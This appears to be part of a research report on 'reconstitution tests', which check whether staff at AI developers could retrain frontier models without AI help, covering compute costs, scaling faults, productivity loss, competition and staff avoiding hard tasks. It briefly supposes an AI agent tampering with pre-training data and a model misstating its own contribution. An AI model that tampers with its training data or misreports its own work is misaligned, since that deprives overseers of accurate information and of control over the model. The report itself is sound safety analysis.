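Whether a retraining looks affordable depends heavily on which budget it comes from. Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Converting this percentage into money requires the total research budget, which Anthropic has not published for 2026.

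Anthropic's research compute plausibly costs between $4.1 billion and $16.4 billion a year. The lower figure is what the company reportedly spent on training its models in 2025, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of its expenses. The higher figure is four times as much and assumes that research compute grew as fast as the company's total compute spending. It may be too high, because Anthropic's spending on all compute and infrastructure, including compute used to serve customers, was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Adding the third quarter brings that total to $18.8 billion.

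| | Research compute of $4.1bn a year | Research compute of $16.4bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety work at 6% | $246m | $984m |
| A $260m run, as a share of all research compute | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| A $260m run, as a share of safety compute | 106% | 26% |
| A $390m run, as a share of safety compute | 159% | 40% |

A retraining that takes 2 to 6% of the research budget would use three months to a little over a year of safety compute. If managers charged it to the safety budget, the people who normally argue for such tests would have to give up evaluations and experiments to run one. Many would reasonably decide that a retraining was a poor use of the budget and propose something smaller, even if nobody involved opposed testing.

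Anthropic's caveats make the comparison less stark. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company stressed that safety research generally needs less compute than frontier training, so its share of compute does not measure the effort devoted to it. The 6% is also a conservative figure, because it excludes work that improves both safety and capabilities and the compute for the classifiers that screen Claude's use, and it covers only a single week. But the compute set aside for safety is the wrong place for a retraining, because safety research seldom needs a large cluster.

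The accounting could also favour a test. Suppose a company had promised to devote at least 10% of its research compute to safety. At the lower budget in the table, a retraining run on other teams' chips, labelled as safety work, would raise the share from 6% to about 12% with no new safety research, so the company might welcome a test that uses a lot of compute.

Rules on what counts as safety work could remove this incentive. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a way to classify activities under limits on the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would rather count too much as capabilities work than too little, since companies could relabel their activities to escape a limit. A retraining uses a great deal of compute and yields a capable model, so it would probably count as capabilities work.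 Under a binding limit, a company would then have to take the compute for the test from the allowance for its next model, unless the rules made an exception.

### What the cheaper substitutes can show

The cheapest substitute for a full run is a written plan. Staff describe who would launch the run, on which machines, with what settings, and how they would restart it after a failure. Like a tabletop exercise, writing the plan can reveal gaps, such as a setting nobody can explain, but it gives almost no evidence that staff could carry out the plan.

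Staff could also repeat only post-training, starting from a pre-trained model that the company already has. This would test the practice environments, the graders and the preference data. Epoch AI assumed that the additional training for OpenAI's early reasoning models took 1 to 30% of the base model's compute. For a $260 million run, that is roughly $3 million to $80 million, and somewhat more in practice because reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently. This substitute is inadequate if the company suspects that an AI agent tampered with the pre-training data, because staff would then have to replace the base model, which the test lets them keep.

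A restart from a saved checkpoint puts people in charge of the full cluster for a short time. A checkpoint is a stored copy of a partly trained model, together with the information needed to continue training. Staff load it, spread it across the chips and train for another week without AI. On a cluster like the one for GPT-4.5, this would cost about $22 million. The original run passed through the same stretch, so organisers can check whether the new loss curve matches the old one. This is the only substitute that covers real machines at real scale, but it doesn't test the launch or any of the decisions behind the checkpoint. One week is also only about a seventeenth of a 122-day run, so a team may meet no serious trouble by luck.

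The scaled-down run is the most complete of the four, since staff go through the whole recipe from raw data to a working model. At 1% of the compute, it would cost about $2.6 million. Developers train many small models for research, so organisers will often have an earlier one to compare with. If the new model reaches the same loss on the same held-out text, staff have probably got the data and the settings right. Loss is informative because researchers can use it to forecast the strength of a model after pre-training, as Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, so post-training needs a separate check.

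A scaled-down run can also become less demanding without anyone deciding that it should. If the company fixes the test's budget at $2.6 million and the cost of its real runs quadruples every year, the test shrinks from 1% of a real run to 0.25% after one year and about 0.06% after two, while its description in the company's documents stays the same. That would be drift, but leaving out a full retraining probably would not be, because its price would rule it out from the first round. The fourfold rate is Anthropic's growth in total spending, and runs have grown less regularly, as GPT-5 showed. Organisers could avoid the drift by setting the size of the test as a percentage of the latest real run.

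### Faults that grow with the size of the run

The more often large runs go wrong in ways that small ones do not, the more a scaled-down run misses. Frontier developers publish little about this, and the most detailed record is already dated. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes 54 days of training at Meta on up to 16,384 H100 chips. There were 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and Meta traced about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults.

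Meta's figures amount to one interruption for every 51,000 chip-hours. If the rate per chip stays the same, the expected time between interruptions depends only on the size of the cluster:

| Chips | Expected time between interruptions |
|---|---|
| 256 | 8 days |
| 16,384 | 3 hours |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes |

A team that trains a small model for a week on 256 chips should expect 0.85 interruptions. If interruptions occur independently, the chance of having none is e^−0.85, or about 43%. The team could therefore pass the test without ever recovering from a hardware failure. Newer chips and networks may fail more or less often than Meta's did, but larger clusters would still be interrupted more often than smaller ones.

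Frequent failures do not always take much human skill to fix. Meta's staff had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, because ordinary software detected most faults and restarted the job. A No-AI rule would still allow that software. If staff only have to keep development going, the task is therefore easier than the number of interruptions suggests. But if they have to rebuild the training code, they must also rebuild the recovery software, and a small cluster will barely test it.

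Sudden jumps in the loss need more judgement. When Google trained its 540-billion-parameter PaLM model in 2022, the loss spiked about 20 times, at irregular intervals. This had not happened in the smaller versions, so a scaled-down run would not have revealed the problem. Staff went back to a checkpoint from shortly before each spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data. They could not fully explain the spikes, because the same batches caused no trouble at a different point in training.

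More recent runs have had mixed results. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported in *Kimi K2* (2025) that it had trained a trillion-parameter model without a single loss spike. The team had seen some of the model's internal values grow out of control in a medium-sized trial, which let it change the training algorithm before starting the large run. The same year, the open research project Marin had repeated loss spikes while training a 32-billion-parameter model and eventually changed the model's architecture partway through.

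OpenAI's staff described a different kind of fault in *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a video discussion that the company released in April 2025. Engineers eventually traced several problems in the run, with apparently unrelated symptoms, to one bug in PyTorch, a widely used software library. The bug was in a basic summing function and only rarely produced a wrong result. Amin Tootoonchian, one of the engineers, said that a keen eye could catch most such faults in smaller runs, but that what is rare there can become catastrophic at scale. This seems true of scaled-down runs in general. They often contain evidence of a fault, but the fault has less time to recur and staff have less reason to look for it.

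### Using a run that the company needs anyway

Developers train large models anyway, which undermines much of the argument from cost. Instead of paying for a second run, a company could use one it had already planned and withhold AI from the people in charge for part of it. The model would still get trained, and the only downside would be the delay.

A cluster like the one used for GPT-4.5 costs about $3.2 million a day. Suppose staff go without AI for ten days and waste two days of computing because they find faults more slowly. The test then costs $6.4 million, or 1.6% of a $390 million run. The two days are a guess, and Chan and colleagues note that data on how well AI helps with monitoring and troubleshooting is still limited. Even if staff lost all ten days, the test would cost $32 million, about a twelfth of the cost of a separate retraining.

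This option is a good answer to the claim that large-scale training is too expensive to test, and any company that cites cost as its reason for leaving the run out should have to explain why it did not choose it. It is a weaker answer to the forecast that companies will leave out the hardest part. The planned run is a commercial product, so if the loss jumps on the fourth day, managers will want to give the engineers their tools back, which would stop the test when it is most informative. They might also choose ten quiet days in the middle of the run rather than the launch, when configuration faults tend to appear.

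The method also tests only whether staff can keep a run going. The company would still need separate drills in which staff rebuild the training code, recipe and data behind the run.

### The estimate for retraining GPT-4

OpenAI's discussion of GPT-4.5 also contains the nearest thing to a public estimate of how many people a rebuild would take. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, asked how small a team could retrain GPT-4 from scratch with everything OpenAI now knew and had built. Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training, guessed five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds. Paino explained that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, a model of GPT-4's class, with methods from the GPT-4.5 project and far fewer people than GPT-4.5 needed.

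The estimate gives some reason to think that people could still rebuild a frontier model. Once a team has solved a problem and kept the solution, a few specialists may be able to repeat work that once occupied a whole company. Daniel Selsam, another of the researchers, added that knowing something is possible makes it much easier to do.

But Altman's question let the team use all of OpenAI's current systems, and a reconstitution test would take some of those away. In 2025 this may have made little difference, because engineers still wrote much of the code themselves. If a developer were asked the same question in late 2026, its systems would include agents that do a large part of the programming, and an answer of five to ten people might mean five to ten people and several thousand agents. A smaller number could therefore reflect greater dependence on AI. Paino could also imagine the best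 five to ten people in the company, while a full test uses ordinary staff.

A company could turn the estimate into a test by giving ten engineers the old recipe, a cluster and a No-AI rule, and asking them to retrain a model of GPT-4's class. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o took between 1 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Denain and Wu's formula gives a cost of about $60 million for the middle of that range, less than a quarter of the cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP run, and newer chips should lower the price further. The run would be large enough to produce hardware failures that are rare on a small cluster. It would still leave out whatever the company has added to its recipe since 2024, which is the part AI is most likely to have written.

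## Competitive tempo and the shortening of tests

A test that needs little computing power can still slow a developer down, because it takes people off the next model while rival companies keep working on theirs. Instead of cancelling the test, managers who feel this pressure can shorten it, move it to a quieter month or assign people whom other projects can spare, but each of these changes makes the result less informative.

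### The cost in staff time

Let s be the factor by which AI raises staff productivity. Someone who loses AI then produces 1/s of their normal daily output, so if n people work without it for d days, the company loses

n × d × (1 − 1/s)

days of normal output. For 100 people and 30 days, the loss is 1,500 days if s is 2 and 2,250 days if s is 4. It can't exceed 3,000 days, which is everything the group would have produced.

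The formula holds when staff carry on with useful work during the test, only more slowly, as they would in a test of whether they can keep development running. But if they spend the month rebuilding a data filter the company already has, the company loses nearly all 3,000 days, whatever the value of s.

A 30-day test also covers less as s rises. In 30 days without AI, staff do 15 days' worth of their normal work if s is 2, but only seven and a half if s is 4. An organiser who wants them to finish the same job as last time has to give them longer. A job that takes w days with AI takes s × w days without it, so the loss becomes n × w × (s − 1), which has no upper limit as s rises. METR (2026) has noted the same problem with its experiments on AI and productivity, which could become more expensive as working without AI takes more extra effort.

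Figures from Anthropic give an idea of how quickly the cost can rise. The company reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), who also ran METR's tabletop game, used this to estimate how much more productive its researchers had become. He assumed that they used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model, productivity then rises with the square root of code output, so s = √8 ≈ 2.8. Applying the same rule to the two previous quarters gives the following costs for 100 people:

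| Quarter | Code per person (2021–2024 = 1) | Implied s | Loss from a 30-day test | Loss from a job that takes 15 days with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1,100 days | 870 days |
| Early 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1,750 days | 2,110 days |
| Spring 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1,940 days | 2,740 days |

Within two quarters, the 30-day test became about 75% more expensive and the fixed job about three times as expensive. A test therefore costs most when a company relies heavily on AI, which is also when it most needs to know whether its staff could manage without AI. Anthropic's reliance has probably grown further since the spring. By August, its interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

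### How uncertain the productivity figure is

Nobody has a reliable value for s. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 rather than 2.8, because AI probably speeds up careful, high-stakes code less than routine code. He says the true figure could be lower still, because AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing and staff may be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. A rough correction for the extra lines brings s down to about 1.8 to 2.1. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

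Surveys show a similar spread. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. Their median estimates were that AI had increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, and their speed by 3 times. The two differ because people take on extra tasks that are only worth doing when AI makes them quick. The speed figure is the better guide to the productivity lost during a reconstitution test if staff must keep doing all their current tasks, while the value figure is better if they may drop the extra ones.

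Both figures may be too high. In an earlier METR study, people overestimated the effect of AI on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. The median answer in Anthropic's own staff survey in March 2026 was 4, which may be too high for the same reason.

When METR (2026) ran an experiment to measure how much AI speeds up developers' work, a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR thinks this probably made its estimate too low, and calls the data unreliable.

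If s is between 1.4 and 4, the 30-day test would lose between 860 and 2,250 days of work. Running a reconstitution test would narrow that range for the company, because the organisers could compare what the same people produced with and without AI. The narrower estimate is a benefit to weigh against the lost work, particularly for a company that has to report how much AI is speeding up its research.

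### Tests and the time between releases

A 30-day test is long compared with the time between some recent model releases. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, a little over five months later. Anthropic launched its Mythos model in early April 2026, according to Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos*, and followed it with Fable 5 in June. The test would have taken up about a fifth of the time between the OpenAI releases and half of the time between the Anthropic releases. Repeating the GPT-4.5 training run, at roughly 122 days, would have taken longer than the gap between Anthropic's releases. Two gaps are too few to establish a typical interval, and staff also spend the time between releases preparing the next model.

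The size of a company's lead probably matters more to its managers than the release calendar. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Ryan Greenblatt's model, in which research labour has an exponent of 0.55, allows a rough estimate of how much of that lead a test would use up. If all of a company's researchers lost AI for 30 days and s was 2.5, progress would slow to 2.5^−0.55 ≈ 0.60 of its normal rate. The company would lose about 12 days of progress, more than an eighth of a three-month lead.

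Few companies would test everyone at once. If a randomly chosen tenth of the researchers took part, total research labour would fall by 6% and the company would lose about one day. Competition is a weak reason to refuse a test of that size. The delay could be longer, though, because researchers are not interchangeable. If the chosen tenth includes the few people who know how to launch a large training run, the run may have to wait until they are free.

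The faster a developer is progressing, the more progress it loses with each day of stopped work. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that rate, a 30-day standstill would lose as much progress as a 60-day one would have before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes, however, that METR would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3, and Lorica adds that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

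### What happened to other safety tests

Developers already run voluntary tests under time pressure, mainly to look for dangerous abilities before they release a model. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for such testing from months to days, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them. The same month, METR wrote that it had done its pre-release tests of OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. That spring, Google DeepMind released its flagship model weeks before it published a safety report. Google said this was because the release was experimental.

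OpenAI's reply deserves some weight, because an automated test can cover as much in a day as a manual one covers in a month. The same defence would not work for a reconstitution test, because automating the staff's part would defeat its purpose, so a shorter reconstitution test examines less.

The comparison with pre-release tests is also less direct because a product has to wait for a pre-release test but not for a reconstitution test. Managers have a reason to hurry a pre-release test but can't easily put it off. They have less reason to rush a reconstitution test that is under way, but they can postpone it repeatedly without missing a deadline. Competition might therefore make companies run reconstitution tests less often before it affects how long the tests last.

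Companies have also written competition into their safety policies. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

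Anthropic went further and changed the basis of its policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. The third version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", reasoning that the overall risk depends on several developers, so one company's restraint has a limited effect.

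That reasoning is less persuasive for reconstitution tests, because the benefit goes largely to the company that runs them. A company whose staff can work without AI is better placed to survive an outage or a compromised model, even if none of its rivals runs a test. Rivalry still matters because of timing, since a test takes days that the company could spend on its next model now, and the company may not need the protection for years.

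### Anthropic's waiting period and delayed training run

Anthropic adopted the clearest recent example of voluntary delay in November 2026. Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. The delay, which he called an experiment, is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models.

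Amodei also proposed that the law require such a wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the difference between those figures and the 14 days Anthropic adopted reflects the pressure on AI companies to keep up. The mathematician Olle Häggström is much harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He calculates that if six more generations of models lead to a loss of control, the 14-day waits would delay it by only 6 × 14 = 84 days. He also complains that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

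Staff keep using AI during a waiting period, so it is not a reconstitution test and provides no evidence of what they could do unaided. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, point out that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The waiting period also applies only to capabilities research, so staff can use the new model for other work from the first day.

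Waiting to use a new model also loses far less work than a test does. Suppose the model would raise each researcher's output from 2.5 to 2.8 times what it would be without AI. Over a 14-day wait, each researcher would lose 1 − 2.5/2.8, or about 11%, of the output they would have had with the new model, which is about one and a half days of work. If they worked without any AI for the same 14 days, they would lose about nine days of work.

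Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety and security by then. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move people into security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

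None of the accounts mentions staff working without AI during those weeks. The delay was a good opportunity for a test, because the people who would have launched the training run presumably had more time than usual. Fixing known security problems may well have been a better use of that time. Reconstitution tests compete with other safety work as well as with the next product, so a slower race does not guarantee that developers will run them.

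The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives its median results:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
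| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

In the group's model, postponing the training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of very wide distributions. He describes the 14-day wait as "non-negligible" and useful practice, but wants a longer one, and the group would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible. Gould and Bostock used the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

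Other critics want a different rule rather than a longer one. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports a waiting period but would require companies to make the model public for at least 90 days before using it to build a successor.

### How much delay developers will accept

Anthropic's decisions are evidence against a simple version of the forecast, that competition rules out anything slow. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, and the company accepted it anyway. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026) and pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them. Investors did not seem to mind, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement (ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training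 of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026), although one day's trading could reflect many other things.

The company also accepted METR's 11-week investigation, which lasted far longer than the 30-day test considered here. But the investigation took little of the company's staff time, because the equivalent of about two and a half METR employees did the work. A reconstitution test with 100 participants would take much more staff time.

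Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition can encourage caution. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Reconstitution tests could spread in the same way if engineers came to value them. However, recruits and customers would see only what a company published, so an easy test could earn it as much credit as a demanding one. This kind of competition might persuade more companies to run tests but also give them a reason to stage the tests.

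How far Anthropic's example extends is also unclear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it, but adds that at other times it does not. Nearly all the delays it has accepted left its staff with the AI they already had. When it kept Mythos from the public in April, its staff were already using the model, which Kwa associates with the jump in their code output early that year. A company's willingness to lose sales by holding back a product is only weak evidence that it would switch off AI internally, which would slow the research that produces its next product.

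One comparison does favour testing. The AI Futures Project estimates that the postponed training run delayed dangerous capabilities by two to three days, and a 30-day test with a tenth of the researchers would set progress back by about one day. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and measure different things. But a company that can accept a six-week delay to its main training run would struggle to argue that a test of that size would slow it down too much.

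### Short, announced tests by people the company can spare

If competition shapes these tests, it should affect their length first. A manager can cut a month to a week and still report that staff worked without AI. The shorter test would disrupt less than a quarter as much work, but it would probably reveal an even smaller fraction of what a month would. For a few days, staff can rely on working code, experiments already running and decisions they made with AI the week before. They can also put off whatever they find difficult until they can use AI again.

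Advance notice would become normal because it reduces disruption. Teams could finish urgent work beforehand, avoid starting anything delicate, and have their agents write down everything people might need. Those notes would be useful, but agents would have no chance to write them before a sudden shutdown.

Developers would also schedule the test between releases. TechSpot's *Workers at OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta say AI is making their jobs* (2026) reports, from BBC interviews, that employees at OpenAI and Anthropic described weeks-long development pushes of more than 90 hours a week. The two companies did not respond to the BBC. A manager is unlikely to take AI away from people working such hours. But an outage or a compromised model could come during a push as easily as at any other time, and a test in a quiet month would not show how exhausted staff would cope.

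Competition would probably distort the choice of team more than any other part of the test, because testing the people who need AI least loses the least output. Over 30 days, someone whose s is 1.5 loses ten days of output, while someone whose s is 4 loses more than 22. A manager who tries to minimise lost output will therefore choose people who work well without AI, and the test will be more likely to pass even if nobody intends to rig it.

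AI may speed up some people's work much more than others'. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 records of coding sessions by seven of its technical staff, and estimated that AI had cut their time on those tasks by a factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person. The analysis covers only tasks on which they chose to use AI, and METR regards its figures as soft upper limits on the true gain. But even a much narrower spread would allow this kind of selection.

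A company could resist some of these pressures by fixing the length of the test before it knows what its rivals will do. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for new models, a minimum testing period that would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. If every frontier developer had to run the same reconstitution test, none would lose ground to the others by taking part. Amodei made a similar case for slowing development in general in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that coordination would give companies time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage.

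Short, announced tests with small teams could have causes other than competition, such as a limited budget or a sensible decision to start small. Timing would help to tell these apart. If competition is responsible, tests should shrink or be postponed when a rival has just released a strong model, and recover when the company is ahead or has paused its own training. If a test stays just as short during a six-week delay, something other than competition is keeping it short.

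## Staff reliance on AI and the avoidance of hard tasks

Even if managers allow enough time for a test and choose a representative team, the participants can keep the hardest work out of it. They usually know best which jobs would be miserable without AI, and they often have some say in which ones they take on. The best evidence that people use this freedom to avoid hard tasks comes from an experiment whose organisers wanted those tasks included.

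### Tasks that METR's developers held back

METR began the experiment in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up programming (METR, 2026). It paid 57 open-source developers $50 an hour to work on their own projects. They had a median of ten years' experience, and ten of them had taken part in an earlier METR study. Developers submitted a description of each task before starting it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for that task, and they recorded how long it took. The data cover more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories.

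Random assignment allows a fair comparison between the tasks that developers submit, but it can't correct for the ones they leave out. Some developers refused to join, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand, explaining that "I will feel so painful if the task is decided as AI-disallowed."

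Developers also left some assigned tasks unfinished. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of their no-AI tasks.

A made-up example shows how much this can distort a result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. By hand, eight would take three hours each, and the other two would take 20 hours each.

| | Hours with AI | Hours without AI | Ratio |
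|---|---|---|---|
| All ten tasks | 20 | 64 | 3.2 |
| Only the eight easier tasks | 16 | 24 | 1.5 |

The developer more than halves their apparent dependence on AI by holding back two of the ten tasks. An organiser who sees only the other eight cannot tell from the recorded times that any are missing.

METR estimated that AI reduced the time tasks took by only 18% for returning developers and 4% for new ones, and the margins of error for both estimates included no effect.

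METR thinks that cutting pay from $150 an hour in the earlier study to $50 probably made developers choosier, but it attributes most of the change to their higher expectations of AI. It also believes the problem affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error in an average. This is less reassuring for a reconstitution test, because a company that needs all twelve components to work has to know about the worst few tasks, which are the ones people hold back.

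METR has proposed running shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps at higher pay, so that more people comply. It has also proposed assigning each developer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it, which would make developers less selective about their tasks but the keenest AI users even less likely to join. Another option is to give everyone a fixed task, which organisers of a reconstitution test could also do. METR also suggests studying records of AI use and asking better survey questions. Because neither requires anyone to give up AI, they avoid the problem but can't replace a reconstitution test.

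### What would change for salaried staff

METR's developers chose their own tasks and could leave one out without penalty. Outright refusal should be rarer at an AI company, because employees can't so easily refuse a test that a manager has assigned and the company pays their full salaries during it. METR also could not see the tasks that developers never submitted, whereas an AI company can record what its staff ask agents to do and check which of those tasks are missing from the test.

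Avoidance could still take less obvious forms. Organisers will often have to ask engineers which jobs would suit a two-week test, and the engineers can steer them away from the worst ones for good reasons. They might say that nobody has properly specified the new reward signal, or that the person who understands the cluster is on call that week. An engineer might also get an agent to finish the most tedious part the day before the test begins. None of this requires deceit, and the engineers may not notice that they are avoiding anything.

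Staff can also do a hard job less thoroughly. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their work, including how much documentation and how many tests they wrote, depended on whether they had AI. A team that rebuilds a data filter without AI might therefore produce one that works on the organisers' sample but that nobody else could safely maintain.

In one respect, a reconstitution test would give staff a stronger incentive to avoid hard tasks than METR's experiment did. In the experiment, a developer who submitted a job that takes two hours with AI and 20 without had a roughly even chance of having to do it by hand, so submitting it added about nine hours of work on average. In a reconstitution test nobody has AI, so an engineer who proposes the same job is certain to spend the extra 18 hours.

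Concern for their reputations may also affect which tasks employees choose. Someone who fears that a failure will make them look replaceable has a reason to prefer an easy task, while someone who wants to prove that the company still needs people may volunteer for the hardest. METR's experiment can't be used to predict which they would choose, because its developers had no job at stake.

### How much of the work AI does

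Avoidance matters more when staff rely on AI for more of their work. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work as of August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. These levels come from an Epoch AI scale that rates how far AI has automated each kind of research task. AI "leads" a task if it completes most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the work.

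Anthropic estimated its percentages from a sample of tasks, and Claude, which did much of the rating, could have overstated or understated its own contribution. Rare tasks also have little effect on an overall share, so the 26% would barely change if staff depended entirely on AI to launch the occasional large training run. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such measures. METR's 11-week investigation has already provided some outside support for the general picture. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's researchers attributed much of the company's faster progress to help from AI.

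Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers a year earlier, in August 2025, and they said they used Claude in 60% of their work. This figure is not directly comparable with the newer ones because it relies on people's own estimates and counts any use of Claude.

OpenAI measures reliance by how much its agents run. According to its *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI computation a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Across the research organisation, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes how fast the spending has recently grown. Neither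 running time nor spending measures useful work, because an agent can run for hours on something that a person would finish in minutes or never attempt.

The decline in researchers' use of human help at OpenAI matters more for a reconstitution test. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Researchers also posted fewer requests in one of the main internal support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where requests rose to make up the difference. The engineers could presumably restart the sessions, but if the company switched off its agents, researchers who had stopped asking people for help would all need it at once.

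OpenAI's researchers still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful AI tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Intervening may keep some of their skills in use, but Bodkin and colleagues note that the intervention rate doesn't show whether people understand the code or only react when the output looks wrong.

Agents are also much better at some jobs than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI figures from November showing that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex programming tasks on inference, the running of finished models. Engineers presumably still get regular practice at the jobs agents fail, so the components that staff would find hardest to run unaided may be the ones AI does well. Monitoring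 a training run is a strong candidate, since people learn its rules of thumb by doing it.

METR expects people to become more selective as AI improves, which is a problem for repeated tests. Suppose the developer in the example takes on more ambitious work, and a year later four of the ten tasks would take 20 hours by hand. If the developer holds back all four, the other six still give a ratio of 1.5, even though the ratio for all ten has risen from 3.2 to 4.9. A company that let its staff propose the tasks would get the same result in both rounds while its dependence on AI grew by half, though nobody had decided to make the test easier.

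### Unwilling, slow or unable

An engineer who fails to rebuild a grader in two weeks may have been unwilling to do the work, too slow to finish it, or unable to do it at all. All three count as failing the test, but they would have very different consequences in a real shutdown.

| | What organisers might see | Effect of extra time | Likely outcome in a real shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | Work put off, or never started | Little | Most people do the work because they have to |
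| Slow | Steady progress, but an unfinished job | The engineer finishes | Depends on how long the company can wait |
| Unable | Repeated wrong turns, or a grader that scores badly | Little, without training or expert help | The company has no working grader |

Engineers' unwillingness to do hard tasks can make a test misleading in either direction. The company will underestimate what they could do in an emergency if they accept hard tasks and then put them off, and overestimate it if they keep those tasks out of the test. In METR's experiment, some developers withheld tasks and others submitted tasks but did not finish them.

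A short deadline makes it easy to mistake slowness for inability. A job that takes four days with AI would take ten days without it for a team that AI makes 2.5 times as productive, and 16 days for a team that AI makes four times as productive. With a ten-day deadline, the first team would pass and the second would fail, although both know how to do the job.

There is less direct evidence of lost ability. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, one of the OpenAI researchers who discussed GPT-4.5, who wrote that human researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take true ownership of research done with models. Selsam added that he barely looks at raw code any more. He does this work himself, but his statement is one person's impression and does not separate lost ability from lost will, since a researcher who no longer reads code may still be able to.

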